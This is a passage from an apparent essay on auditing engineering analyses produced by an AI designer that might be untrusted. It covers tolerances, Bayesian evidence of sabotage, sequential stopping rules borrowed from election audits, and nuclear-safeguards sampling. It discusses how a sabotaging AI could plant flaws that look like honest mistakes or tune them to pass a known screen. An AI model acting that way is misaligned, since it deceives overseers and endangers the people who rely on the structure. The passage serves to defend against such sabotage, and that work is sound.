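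Specialists with advanced software also disagree. At the first Drag Prediction Workshop in 2001, 18 participants submitted 38 calculations of the air resistance of the same aircraft model. According to Morrison and colleagues, the results at a fixed lift spanned 270 drag counts (a count is 0.0001 of the drag coefficient), while the industry wants accuracy within one count. Later workshops showed that mesh size mattered more than the choice of turbulence model, and when the organisers supplied a common family of meshes in 2012, the scatter clearly shrank. The cause of the remaining scatter is still an open question, since the AIAA, the professional body behind the workshops, included a working group on it in its latest programme.

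Auditors should be careful about copying the common meshes. Two analyses on the same bad mesh may agree and both be wrong, as could have happened at Sleipner. It is better for each side to refine its own mesh until the result barely changes, and then compare. Morrison and colleagues warn that an average of the two results is not necessarily closer to the truth, and that people should find out why an outlier differs before they dismiss it.

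### How wide should the tolerance be?

The tolerance is the largest difference that auditors accept without investigating. Lei, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *MarkovSim*, used a 10% tolerance to grade an AI system that builds and runs finite element models. The system, running on the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted each of six problems with published answers three times, and 16 of the 18 runs came within 10% of the published answer. Lei and colleagues say that, in their experience, this tolerance cleanly separates sound models from genuine errors.

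The runs are consistent with that, but they hardly test it. The passing results were at most 7.8% off. Only one run produced a wrong value, a stress of the right size with the wrong sign, which counts as an error of 198%. The other failed run produced no value. These tests don't show how often a real mistake would change the answer by only 5%, or how often a sound model would be 12% off.

To see what the tolerance does, suppose that for sound analyses, the gap between the re-derived stress and the designer's follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 5%. About two-thirds of the gaps are smaller than 5%. If the designer has understated the stress, the curve shifts by the size of the error. The third column of the table gives the time lost if all 40 spot checks are of sound analyses and each flagged difference takes 20 hours to resolve, as in the earlier example.

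| Tolerance | Sound analyses flagged | Hours lost to false alarms | 4% errors flagged | 10% errors flagged | 20% errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 254 | 46% | 84% | over 99% |
| 10% | 4.6% | 36 | 12% | 50% | 98% |
| 15% | 0.3% | 2 | 1.4% | 16% | 84% |

With a 5% tolerance, false alarms alone would take more than the 200 hours that the 800-hour budget allows for resolving differences. With a 15% tolerance they take almost no time, but the audit misses five out of six errors of 10%. Even with the narrowest tolerance, the audit misses more than half of the 4% errors, the size of the correction factor in the GKN trial, so auditors still need to compare the inputs directly.

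Reducing the scatter helps more than adjusting the tolerance. If finer meshes and better material data cut the standard deviation to 2%, a 5% tolerance would flag 1.2% of sound analyses and 99% of those with a 10% error.

A single percentage tolerance for all analyses is also too crude, because the effect of a gap on safety depends on the margin. Suppose the analysis whose stress came out 9% higher had reported a margin of 0.08. The gap is within a 10% tolerance, but the re-derived margin is 1.08 ÷ 1.09 − 1, or about −0.01. Auditors should investigate every case in which the re-derived margin is negative, however small the gap. They should also set the tolerance before they see any results, because otherwise a team that is running late will find reasons to widen it.

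### Is a flaw evidence of sabotage?

Once the auditors have confirmed that the designer's analysis is wrong, they will want to know whether the flaw was deliberate. Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence on the odds:

odds of sabotage after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if sabotaging ÷ chance of the evidence if honest)

Suppose the users initially think there is a 1% chance that the designer is a saboteur. An honest designer would leave flaws in 20 of the 400 analyses. A saboteur would make the same mistakes and deliberately add a flaw to one more analysis. Forty perfect spot checks would find at least one flaw 88.5% of the time if the designer is honest and 89.7% of the time if it is a saboteur. Finding a flaw is only 1.01 times as likely with a saboteur, so it leaves the users' suspicion at about 1%. Honest error on this scale is realistic, given that a quarter of the 103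 buildings in Japan's first survey had errors and none had falsified calculations.

The result is very different for a designer that rarely makes mistakes. If only one honest delivery in 50 contained a flaw, and never more than one, the spot checks would find a flaw in 0.2% of honest deliveries and 10.2% of a saboteur's. The ratio is now 51, so finding a flaw raises the suspicion of sabotage from 1% to 34%. A flaw therefore becomes more suspicious as AI designers become more accurate, although honest error is still the more likely explanation in this example.

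Some patterns of error, such as a consistent direction, are stronger evidence of sabotage than a single flaw. If honest errors are equally likely to overstate or understate the stress, and deliberate ones always understate it, each unrelated error that understates it doubles the odds of sabotage. Five in a row would raise the probability from 1% to 24%. But honest errors may not be evenly balanced. A designer that rechecks its work only when the analysis shows a part failing will remove many of the errors that overstate stress and leave the others in place. If 80% of its remaining honest errors understate the stress, five in a row raise the probability from 1% to only 3%.

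One wrong assumption can cause mismatches in dozens of analyses, and the auditors should count it once. A consistent gap may not be an error at all. In the tests by Lei and colleagues, all three runs on a tapered beam came out 7.0 to 7.8% above the published stress, and all three passed as sound. Different errors that each happen to hide a failure would be more worrying, such as a wrong load in one analysis, a wrong strength in another and a wrong support in a third. A mistake that came back after the auditors had pointed it out would also be worrying.

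The location of the flaws also matters. Suppose 60 of the 400 analyses concern parts whose failure would bring down the structure. If honest mistakes were equally likely in every analysis, three unrelated flaws would all be among those 60 only about 0.3% of the time. This calculation works only for flaws found by random spot checks, since auditors who looked mainly at critical parts would find most of the flaws there. Critical analyses may also be harder than average, which would make honest mistakes more common in them.

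The designer's notes may provide the most specific evidence. If they give the pump's start-up force as 12,000 newtons and the input file contains 6,000, the designer had the right figure and didn't use it. That could still be a copying slip or an outdated file. The mismatch is harder to excuse if the designer then defends the lower figure in the report with a reason that appears nowhere in the notes. Auditors can make such comparisons easier by requiring a full working record. MarkovSim, for example, saves every attempt at each step with its script, check results and a diagnosis. Fröderberg and Thelandersson recommend that human engineers document all their assumptions, including those that seem obvious.

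Clean notes are weak evidence of innocence because the designer writes them. A saboteur can also choose flaws that look like ordinary mistakes. The auditors may therefore never know whether a flaw was deliberate, so the response to it shouldn't have to wait until they do.

### From one mismatch to the rest of the delivery

Suppose a spot check on a floor beam gives a stress of 175 MPa where the designer reported 140 MPa. With a strength of 250 MPa and a safety factor of 1.5, the margin falls from 0.19 to −0.05.

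The auditors should first confirm the discrepancy and find its cause, because the error could be in the re-derivation. They compare the inputs one at a time and find that the designer used a load of 20 newtons per millimetre and the second team used 25, because the designer had left out the weight of the partition walls. The auditors then put the higher load into a copy of the designer's model. If the stress rises to 175 MPa, the missing walls explain the whole gap. If it rises only to 165 MPa, there is a second cause. The auditors should check any explanation the designer offers. If nobody can explain the gap, a third analyst who has seen neither result should redo the analysis.

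The next step is to assess how the flaw affects safety. This beam fails the requirement, but 175 MPa is below the stress at which the steel deforms permanently, so the beam is unlikely to collapse under the specified load. If it is already installed, the building's users can limit the load on that floor while engineers work out a repair. Other flaws might justify evacuating the building.

The auditors then search for every analysis that shares the cause. If 12 analyses use the load table that omits the partition walls, a simple program can find them all. Some may concern columns that carry several floors, where the missing weight adds up.

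More checking is needed after the designer has corrected those 12, because that search could find only one kind of mistake. If a random sample of 40 contains one flawed analysis, the best estimate for the delivery of 400 is ten flawed analyses, and the auditors can rule out only totals of 44 or more with 95% confidence. The shared cause may account for all of the flaws or only some.

Repairs can also go wrong or create false confidence. In one MarkovSim run, the system found and repaired a fault, then reported the stress with the wrong sign. Its own checks and the more capable AI model acting as supervising engineer both missed the error. In another run, a unit mismatch became apparent only when the system extracted the results, and the attempted repair damaged the model so badly that the run ended without an answer.

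If the designer introduced the flaw deliberately, merely asking for a correction also imposes no penalty, so it does nothing to deter another.

### A stopping rule from election audits

When a spot check finds a flaw, the auditors need to enlarge the random sample, and they should decide by how much before the audit begins. Suppose 20 of the 400 analyses are flawed, and the auditors check 40 at random without missing any flaws in them. They have a 12% chance of drawing a sample with no flawed analyses. If they draw a new sample after each bad one and ignore the earlier results, they have a 46% chance of getting a clean sample within five tries.

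Risk-limiting audits of elections avoid this problem. Officials draw paper ballots at random and compare each one with the voting machine's record of it. They continue until they have strong evidence that a full hand count would confirm the winner, or until they have counted every ballot by hand (Lindeman and Stark, 2012, *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*). The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full count when the declared winner actually lost. It applies whether the cause was a software bug, a human mistake or fraud, so the officials don't need to establish which it was.

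For a risk limit of 10%, the audit can stop when the number of ballots examined reaches:

(4.8 + 1.4 × (o₁ + 5o₂ − 0.6u₁ − 4.4u₂)) ÷ m

Here m is the winner's lead divided by the number of ballots cast. Among the examined ballots, o₁ and o₂ are the numbers on which the machine's record overstated the lead by one vote and by two votes, and u₁ and u₂ are the numbers on which it understated the lead by one and by two. If the winner has 4,000 votes and the runner-up 3,500, out of 10,000 ballots, m is 0.05 and the audit can stop after 96 ballots if it finds no errors. Each one-vote overstatement adds 28 ballots, and each two-vote overstatement adds 140. If the lead were only 0.2% of the ballots, the audit would need to examine 2,400 even if it found no errors.

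In Merced County, California, officials used this method after the November 2011 election. They drew 198 of the 7,120 ballots, found no differences and stopped.

In an election audit, an error in the loser's favour doesn't fully cancel one in the winner's favour. *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits*, a set of course notes, gives formulas for a running figure that has to fall to the risk limit. A one-vote error in the winner's favour nearly doubles that figure, while one in the loser's favour cuts it by only about a third. Engineering auditors have even less reason to let errors cancel, since a beam that is stronger than reported doesn't strengthen a weak one elsewhere.

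An engineering audit could use a similar rule, based on the sequential test that Lindeman and Stark use for a simpler kind of election audit. The auditors start with the number 1 and draw analyses at random, allowing repeats. They multiply the number by 10/11 for each sound analysis and by 10 for each flawed one. Each factor is the probability of that result if 10% of the analyses are flawed, divided by its probability if only 1% are (0.90 ÷ 0.99 and 0.10 ÷ 0.01). The auditors stop when the number falls to 0.05 or when they have re-derived every analysis. If 40 or more of the 400 analyses are flawed, and the checks recognise every flaw, the chance that the auditors stop before re-deriving them all is at most 5%.

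| Flawed analyses drawn | Draws needed before stopping | Expert hours, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 640 |
| 1 | 57 | 1,140 |
| 2 | 82 | 1,640 |
| 3 | 107 | 2,140 |

A flawed analysis stays in the count after the designer has corrected it, because it is still evidence about the unchecked analyses. The auditors may switch to redoing every analysis at any point, but they may not stop before the rule allows it. A single flaw pushes the audit past its 800-hour budget, so the rule is credible only if the users have a reserve.

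Passing this audit is evidence that flaws are not widespread, but the audit can easily miss a single flaw, so it does not replace re-deriving the most critical load cases. A stricter version that guards against 20 flawed analyses instead of 40 needs 73 draws if no flaws are found, plus 40 more for each flaw found.

The rule also depends on a complete list of analyses. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) points out that errors in the list of ballots can invalidate an election audit if they are about as large as the winner's lead. It proposes getting a rough count that doesn't depend on the voting machines, for example by weighing the ballots, and then counting a random selection of batches exactly. Engineering auditors can check the list of analyses against their own list of load cases.

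### When to stop relying on the designer

Suspending reliance on the designer means its analyses no longer count as evidence of safety. The design may still be good, but somebody else has to show that it is. Redoing all 400 analyses would take ten times the budget, so the users will be reluctant to suspend reliance unless they have agreed beforehand on the conditions for doing so.

Reasonable conditions would be a second serious flaw with an unrelated cause, a false explanation from the designer, or a file that no longer matches the hash the auditors collected. The first does not require evidence of intent, because a designer that keeps hiding failures by accident is no safer to rely on than one that does it on purpose. The other two concern the designer's honesty more directly, but a corrupted file or a confused explanation can have an innocent cause, so the auditors should confirm the facts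 before they act.

The suspension should cover every copy of the underlying model and any work it has already delivered to other projects. Before lifting it, the users should do more than correct the known flaws. They should understand why the flaws occurred and why the designer's own checks missed them, and then audit a new delivery as if the designer had no track record.

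## How should a fixed budget be divided?

Nuclear inspectors also must choose between quick checks on many items and accurate checks on a few. Their method for dividing the work is more developed than the one engineers use, so it is a good starting point for allocating the 800-hour budget.

### How nuclear inspectors divide their measurements

The IAEA's safeguards glossary distinguishes three sizes of defect. In a gross defect, all or most of an item's declared material is missing. In a partial defect, some of it is missing, and in a bias defect, only a small fraction is missing. Quick methods detect gross defects, but only slow, accurate ones detect bias defects. A thief who needs a certain amount can either empty a few items, which almost any check would reveal, or take a little from many.

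Geist gives an example of a plan that allows for this. A fuel factory has 200 items, each with 5 kilograms of uranium-235, and the inspectors want a 50% chance of detecting the loss of 75 kilograms. The plan calls for ten measurements, six with the quickest method, three with an intermediate one and one with the most accurate. The intermediate method detects a shortage of about 15% or more in an item. A thief who stays below that has to tamper with more than 100 of the 200 items to take 75 kilograms, so a single accurate measurement has at least a 50% chance of falling on one of them.

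Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, a 2021 paper, set out the full calculation. Inspectors sort the items into groups of similar type and size and draw a separate random sample from each group, using up to three methods. Let δ be a method's typical relative error and f the share of an item's material that is missing. The inspectors report a defect if the measured amount is more than 3δ below the declared amount, so:

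identification probability = Φ((f − 3δ) ÷ ((1 − f) × δ))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z standard deviations, so Φ(0) is 50%. The table applies the formula to the three methods the paper assumes for enriched uranium.

| Material missing from the item | Method with 15% error | Method with 2% error | Method with 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 20% | 2% | over 99% | over 99% |
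| 5% | 0.3% | 30% | over 99% |
| 0.25% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 31% |

The inspectors combine these figures with the chance of selecting a tampered item. They repeat the calculation for each number of items the thief might tamper with and report the lowest detection probability, which is the result if the thief makes the best possible choice.

Bevill and colleagues apply this to an imaginary enrichment plant with realistic figures. It has 1,800 cylinders of depleted, enriched and natural uranium, and the inspectors make 137 measurements, only 16 of them with the most accurate methods. If the thief takes everything from one group, the lowest detection probability is 13.2%, for natural uranium. The thief can lower the probability to 11.2% by taking about four-fifths of the required amount from the enriched group and a fifth from the depleted group.

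The combination works because four-fifths of the amount is 59.8 kilograms, which just fits in one 60-kilogram cylinder. The inspectors measure 44 of the 500 enriched cylinders, so they have an 8.8% chance of checking that one. The theft from the depleted group has a 2.6% chance of detection, which makes the overall chance 1 − (1 − 0.088) × (1 − 0.026), or 11.2%. The combination includes no natural uranium, although that is the weakest group on its own. Bevill and colleagues suggest that inspectors could move a fixed amount of effort between groups to make the worst-case chance of detection as high as possible.

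None of this counts the inspectors' time, which *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) includes. An experienced inspector can look at a spent fuel assembly through a viewing device in three seconds, but will notice tampering only if all the fuel pins are gone. A scan that can reveal a single missing pin takes seven minutes. In a pond of 2,000 assemblies, viewing 1,980 and scanning the other 20 takes about four hours. This inspection would certainly catch a thief who emptied the assemblies completely, but would have less than a 3% chance of catching one who left a single pin in each.

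An intermediate instrument saves a lot of inspection time. Inspectors in the same pond would need about 125 hours to reach a 90% detection probability with only the viewing device and the scanner. They would need about 79 hours if they replaced the viewing device with a camera that takes a minute and can detect when 30% of the pins are missing. Engineering auditors could likewise look for a check between the half-hour screen and the 20-hour re-derivation, such as a two-hour calculation with a simplified model.

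### Where the comparison with engineering fails

A thief who takes less from each item has to tamper with more items to steal the same total. An AI designer doesn't face this trade-off, because a single flaw may be enough to compromise the design.

Nuclear measurements also form a hierarchy, in which the accurate method detects everything the quick one does and more, but engineering checks don't. A program that compares input files with the requirements can catch a missed 4% correction but miss a wrong support that raises the stress by 50%. Auditors therefore can't calculate the identification probability from the size of an error the way nuclear inspectors do.

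The nuclear calculation also makes simplifying assumptions, such as that a thief takes the same amount from every tampered item. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* (2021) tested this one and found that the effectiveness of partial-defect measurements was considerably more complicated than the standard model suggests.

The idea of spreading a theft across groups does apply to engineering analyses. Suppose one analysis calculates the load on a beam and another establishes the strength of its steel, and together they give a margin of 0.10. If the true load is 6% higher than reported, the margin is still positive, at 0.04. If the reported strength is also 6% higher than the true strength, the margin is 1.10 ÷ (1.06 × 1.06) − 1, or about −0.02. Each error is within a 10% tolerance, so auditors who check each analysis separately would accept both. They need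 to recalculate the final margin using the re-derived load and strength.

Besides testing each item, inspectors can test the total difference across a group, an approach that Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2023) study in *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests and the stratum D-statistic*. In engineering, this takes almost no extra work once the spot checks are complete. If honest differences have a standard deviation of 5%, the average of 40 has a standard deviation of only 0.8%. A 4% correction missing from every analysis would usually pass a 10% tolerance in any one comparison, but it would shift the average by five standard deviations. A consistent difference in method could cause the same shift, so the auditors would still have to find the cause. The average does not help detect a flaw in a single analysis.

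### Three ways to spend 800 hours

The 400 analyses again take 20 hours each to re-derive and half an hour each to screen. The users could spend their 800 hours in three ways:

- **Policy A:** re-derive 40 analyses chosen at random.
- **Policy B:** re-derive the 40 analyses with the smallest reported margins.
- **Policy C:** screen everything for 200 hours, re-derive the 20 or so analyses that the screen flags, and use the last ten re-derivations for five random analyses and five critical ones.

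For policy C, suppose that the screen has a hit rate of 50% on the flaws it can detect and a false alarm rate of 5%. Both figures are assumptions; in the tests on planted errors, hit rates ranged from under 3% to over 90%, depending on the model and the kind of error. The assumed false alarm rate produces about 20 flags. If there are more, the auditors check them in the time set aside for the last ten re-derivations.

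Suppose also that re-deriving a flawed analysis reveals the flaw 80% of the time, and that 60 of the analyses cover parts whose failure would bring down the structure. The auditors identify these 60 from the drawings, without using the designer's margins, and pick the five critical cases from them at random. The table shows the chance of detecting a single flaw.

| The flaw | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
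|---|---|---|---|
| One the screen can see | 8% | 8% | 41% |
| One the screen can't see | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| One the screen can't see, in a critical part with a large reported margin | 8% | 0% | 12% |

In the first two rows, the flaw is equally likely to be in any of the 400 analyses. Policy C is about five times as likely as policy A to catch a flaw the screen can detect. It is less likely to catch one the screen can't detect, because screening takes up the time for ten re-derivations. The screen flags an analysis with such a flaw only as often as it flags a sound one, so policy C amounts to 30 random checks instead of 40.

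Policy B never finds the flaw in the third row, because the flaw raises the analysis's reported margin enough to take it out of the 40 smallest. The table slightly understates the value of policy B, which is by far the best at catching small errors. In the earlier example, where a 10% error is dangerous only if the reported margin is below 0.1, policy B catches the error 53% of the time.

The figures for policy C also assume that the designer can't predict what the screen will flag. If the designer can run the same screen, it can make sure a flawed analysis passes. Only the last ten re-derivations can then find the flaw, and the 6% in the second row falls to about 2%. If the flaw is in a part the auditors don't consider critical, the figure falls to about 1%. Policy A gives 8% whatever the designer does, so an inspector who judged each policy by its worst case, as the IAEA does, would choose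 policy A.

Policy C is usually better for honest errors. If the designer isn't trying to avoid the screen, policy C catches more flaws than policy A as long as at least 6% of the flaws are of a kind the screen can detect. Users who worry about both error and sabotage should keep the details of the screen from the designer and make the screen as quick as possible. If screening took 40 hours instead of 200, the auditors could still do 38 re-derivations, and the chance of catching a flaw the screen can't detect would be 7.6%, almost the same as under policy A.

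### How the results depend on the assumptions

Even a poor screen can be worth using, because policy C catches a particular kind of flaw more often than policy A if the screen's hit rate for that kind is above about 8%. Policy C's detection probability is 18% with a hit rate of 20%, and 64% with a hit rate of 80%.

The screen's false alarm rate matters just as much. If the screen flags 10% of sound analyses, auditors have about 40 flagged analyses but can re-derive only 20, and the chance of catching a visible flaw falls from 41% to 21%. That chance is 11% at a false alarm rate of 20%, and at about 30% the screen is no better than policy A. Reducing the rate from 5% to 2% barely raises the chance of catching a visible flaw, but it frees 12 re-derivations for random and critical cases. Auditors should therefore adjust the screen so that it flags no more analyses than they have time to re-derive.

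The price of a re-derivation has the largest effect. The table keeps the hit rate at 50% and the false alarm rate at 5%.

| Hours per re-derivation | Policy A, any flaw | Policy C, flaw the screen can see | Policy C, flaw the screen can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4% | 29% | 3% |
| 20 | 8% | 41% | 6% |
| 8 | 20% | 46% | 15% |
| 2 | 80% | 69% | 60% |

If each re-derivation takes 40 hours, policy C leaves time for only 15, all of them on flagged analyses. At eight hours, the time needed when AI builds most of the second model, policy C is still well ahead in catching visible flaws, but its lead is much smaller. The two policies catch visible flaws equally well at about two and a half hours. At two hours, the budget is enough to re-derive everything, so screening only wastes time. Screening would therefore become unnecessary if independent re-derivation took few enough hours, but resolving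 the differences would have to take less time too.

Having fewer analyses to check helps in the same way. Bańka and Chudziak recommend either expanding the checking as the output grows or limiting the output's length. An engineering client could ask for fewer load cases, each severe enough to cover several of the original ones. With 160 analyses instead of 400, 40 re-derivations would cover a quarter of them rather than a tenth. The structure would probably be heavier, and someone would have to confirm that each new case is at least as severe as the ones it replaces.

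### When does redoing everything pay?

So far the budget has been fixed at 800 hours, but that may be the wrong amount. Redoing everything is worth the extra money if:

probability of a dangerous flaw × harm it would do × gain in detection probability > extra cost

This assumes that users who find a flaw can correct it with little effort before it does any harm. Redoing all 400 analyses takes 7,200 more expert hours than policy A and raises the probability of detecting a single flaw from 8% to 80%, a gain of 0.72. With harm also measured in expert hours, the extra work is justified only when the probability of the flaw times the harm it would do exceeds 7,200 ÷ 0.72, or 10,000 hours.

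Each random re-derivation takes 20 hours and adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of catching a single flaw, whether it is the first or the last, so if the first is worth doing, all of them are. The threshold for redoing everything is therefore 10,000 hours, the same as for the first 40 spot checks. For a loss like that of Sleipner A, a one in 700 chance of a fatal flaw justifies redoing everything. Papadakis describes a similar rule for factories, which the statistician W. E. Deming derived. Under that rule, the best choice is always to inspect either everything or nothing. In the manufacturing cases that Papadakis analyzed, full inspection saved money where it met the rule's criterion, and in several of them it remained necessary indefinitely.

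Deming's rule assumes that the factory monitors its process continuously and that no batches made while the process was out of control reach the inspector. Nobody can guarantee this for an untrusted designer, so "inspect nothing" is much riskier advice here than in a factory.

The choice is less stark if there may be many flaws and finding one leads the auditors to the rest. With 20 flawed analyses, 40 spot checks have an 82% chance of finding at least one, so they are worthwhile if the probability times the harm exceeds about 1,000 hours. Redoing everything adds only another 18 percentage points, and the probability times the harm would have to exceed 40,000 hours to justify that. Spot checks are therefore an efficient way to catch widespread carelessness, and the reason to redo everything is the possibility of a rare fatal flaw.

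Good screening also raises the threshold for redoing everything. Compared with policy C, redoing everything adds only 39 percentage points to the chance of catching a flaw the screen can detect, so the flaw's probability times its harm would have to exceed about 18,500 hours to justify the extra work. For a flaw the screen can't detect, the threshold stays close to 10,000 hours.

### Redoing the critical analyses and sampling the rest

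The same condition applies to each analysis separately. A re-derivation takes 20 hours and detects a flaw 80% of the time, so it is worth doing if the probability of a dangerous flaw in that analysis, multiplied by the harm in hours, exceeds 25 hours (20 / 0.8).

Suppose the delivery has a 1% chance of containing one dangerous flaw, which is equally likely to be in any of the 400 analyses. The failure of a critical part would waste 7 million hours, and the failure of any other part would waste 20,000. Re-deriving an analysis takes 20 hours, and saves an average of 140 hours if the part is critical and 0.4 hours if it isn't. Re-deriving all 60 critical analyses would therefore take 1,200 hours and save an average of 8,400, while re-deriving the other 340 would take 6,800 hours and save an average of only 136.

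Financial auditors already work this way. Under *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling for US public companies, auditors should examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, such as one large enough that an error in it alone could exceed the tolerable amount. They then sample from the rest. In offshore engineering, DNV GL similarly defines high, medium and low levels of verification for structures.

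The table compares this mixed policy with the extremes, again for a single flaw and without screening.

| Policy | Expert hours | Flaw in a critical analysis | Flaw in another analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 random re-derivations | 800 | 8% | 8% |
| All 60 critical analyses and 20 of the others | 1,600 | 80% | 5% |
| All 60 critical analyses and 40 of the others, at 8 hours each | 800 | 80% | 9% |
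| Everything | 8,000 | 80% | 80% |

Auditing the 60 critical analyses at 20 hours each would take 1,200 hours, which is 400 more than the budget. The calculation above shows that the extra hours would be worth their cost, so the users should ask for a larger budget before leaving out any critical analyses. If each audit takes eight hours instead, the mixed policy fits within the original 800 hours.

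The random checks on the other 340 analyses may be worth more than the estimated 0.4 hours saved for 20 spent, because the auditors may have misjudged which parts are critical and the 1% chance of a flaw may be too low. A flaw found in a routine analysis would be a reason to revisit both guesses. Without the random checks, the designer could also predict that nobody would re-derive its routine work.

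Even for the critical analyses, the detection probability reaches only 80%. The remaining 20% is what *AS 2315* calls nonsampling risk, the risk that auditors examine every item and still fail to recognise an error. If a second re-derivation missed flaws independently of the first, it would raise the detection probability to 96% and save an average of 28 hours per critical analysis, still more than the 20 hours it takes. In practice, two checks often miss the same common-mode errors, so a physical test may be a better use of the budget.

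If the budget can't grow and re-derivation still takes 20 hours, the auditors could re-derive 35 of the 60 critical analyses, chosen at random, and five of the others. This would catch a flaw in a critical analysis 47% of the time. For some of the remaining parts, it may be cheaper to add material than to check the calculation. Making the pump bracket 120 millimetres deep instead of 100 would add about 1.6 kilograms of steel and cut the true start-up stress from 180 to 125 MPa. The true margin would rise from −0.07 to 0.33, so the bracket would meet the requirement even though the analyst had used half the correct force. On an aircraft, where added weight matters more, the 20 hours of checking would usually be cheaper.
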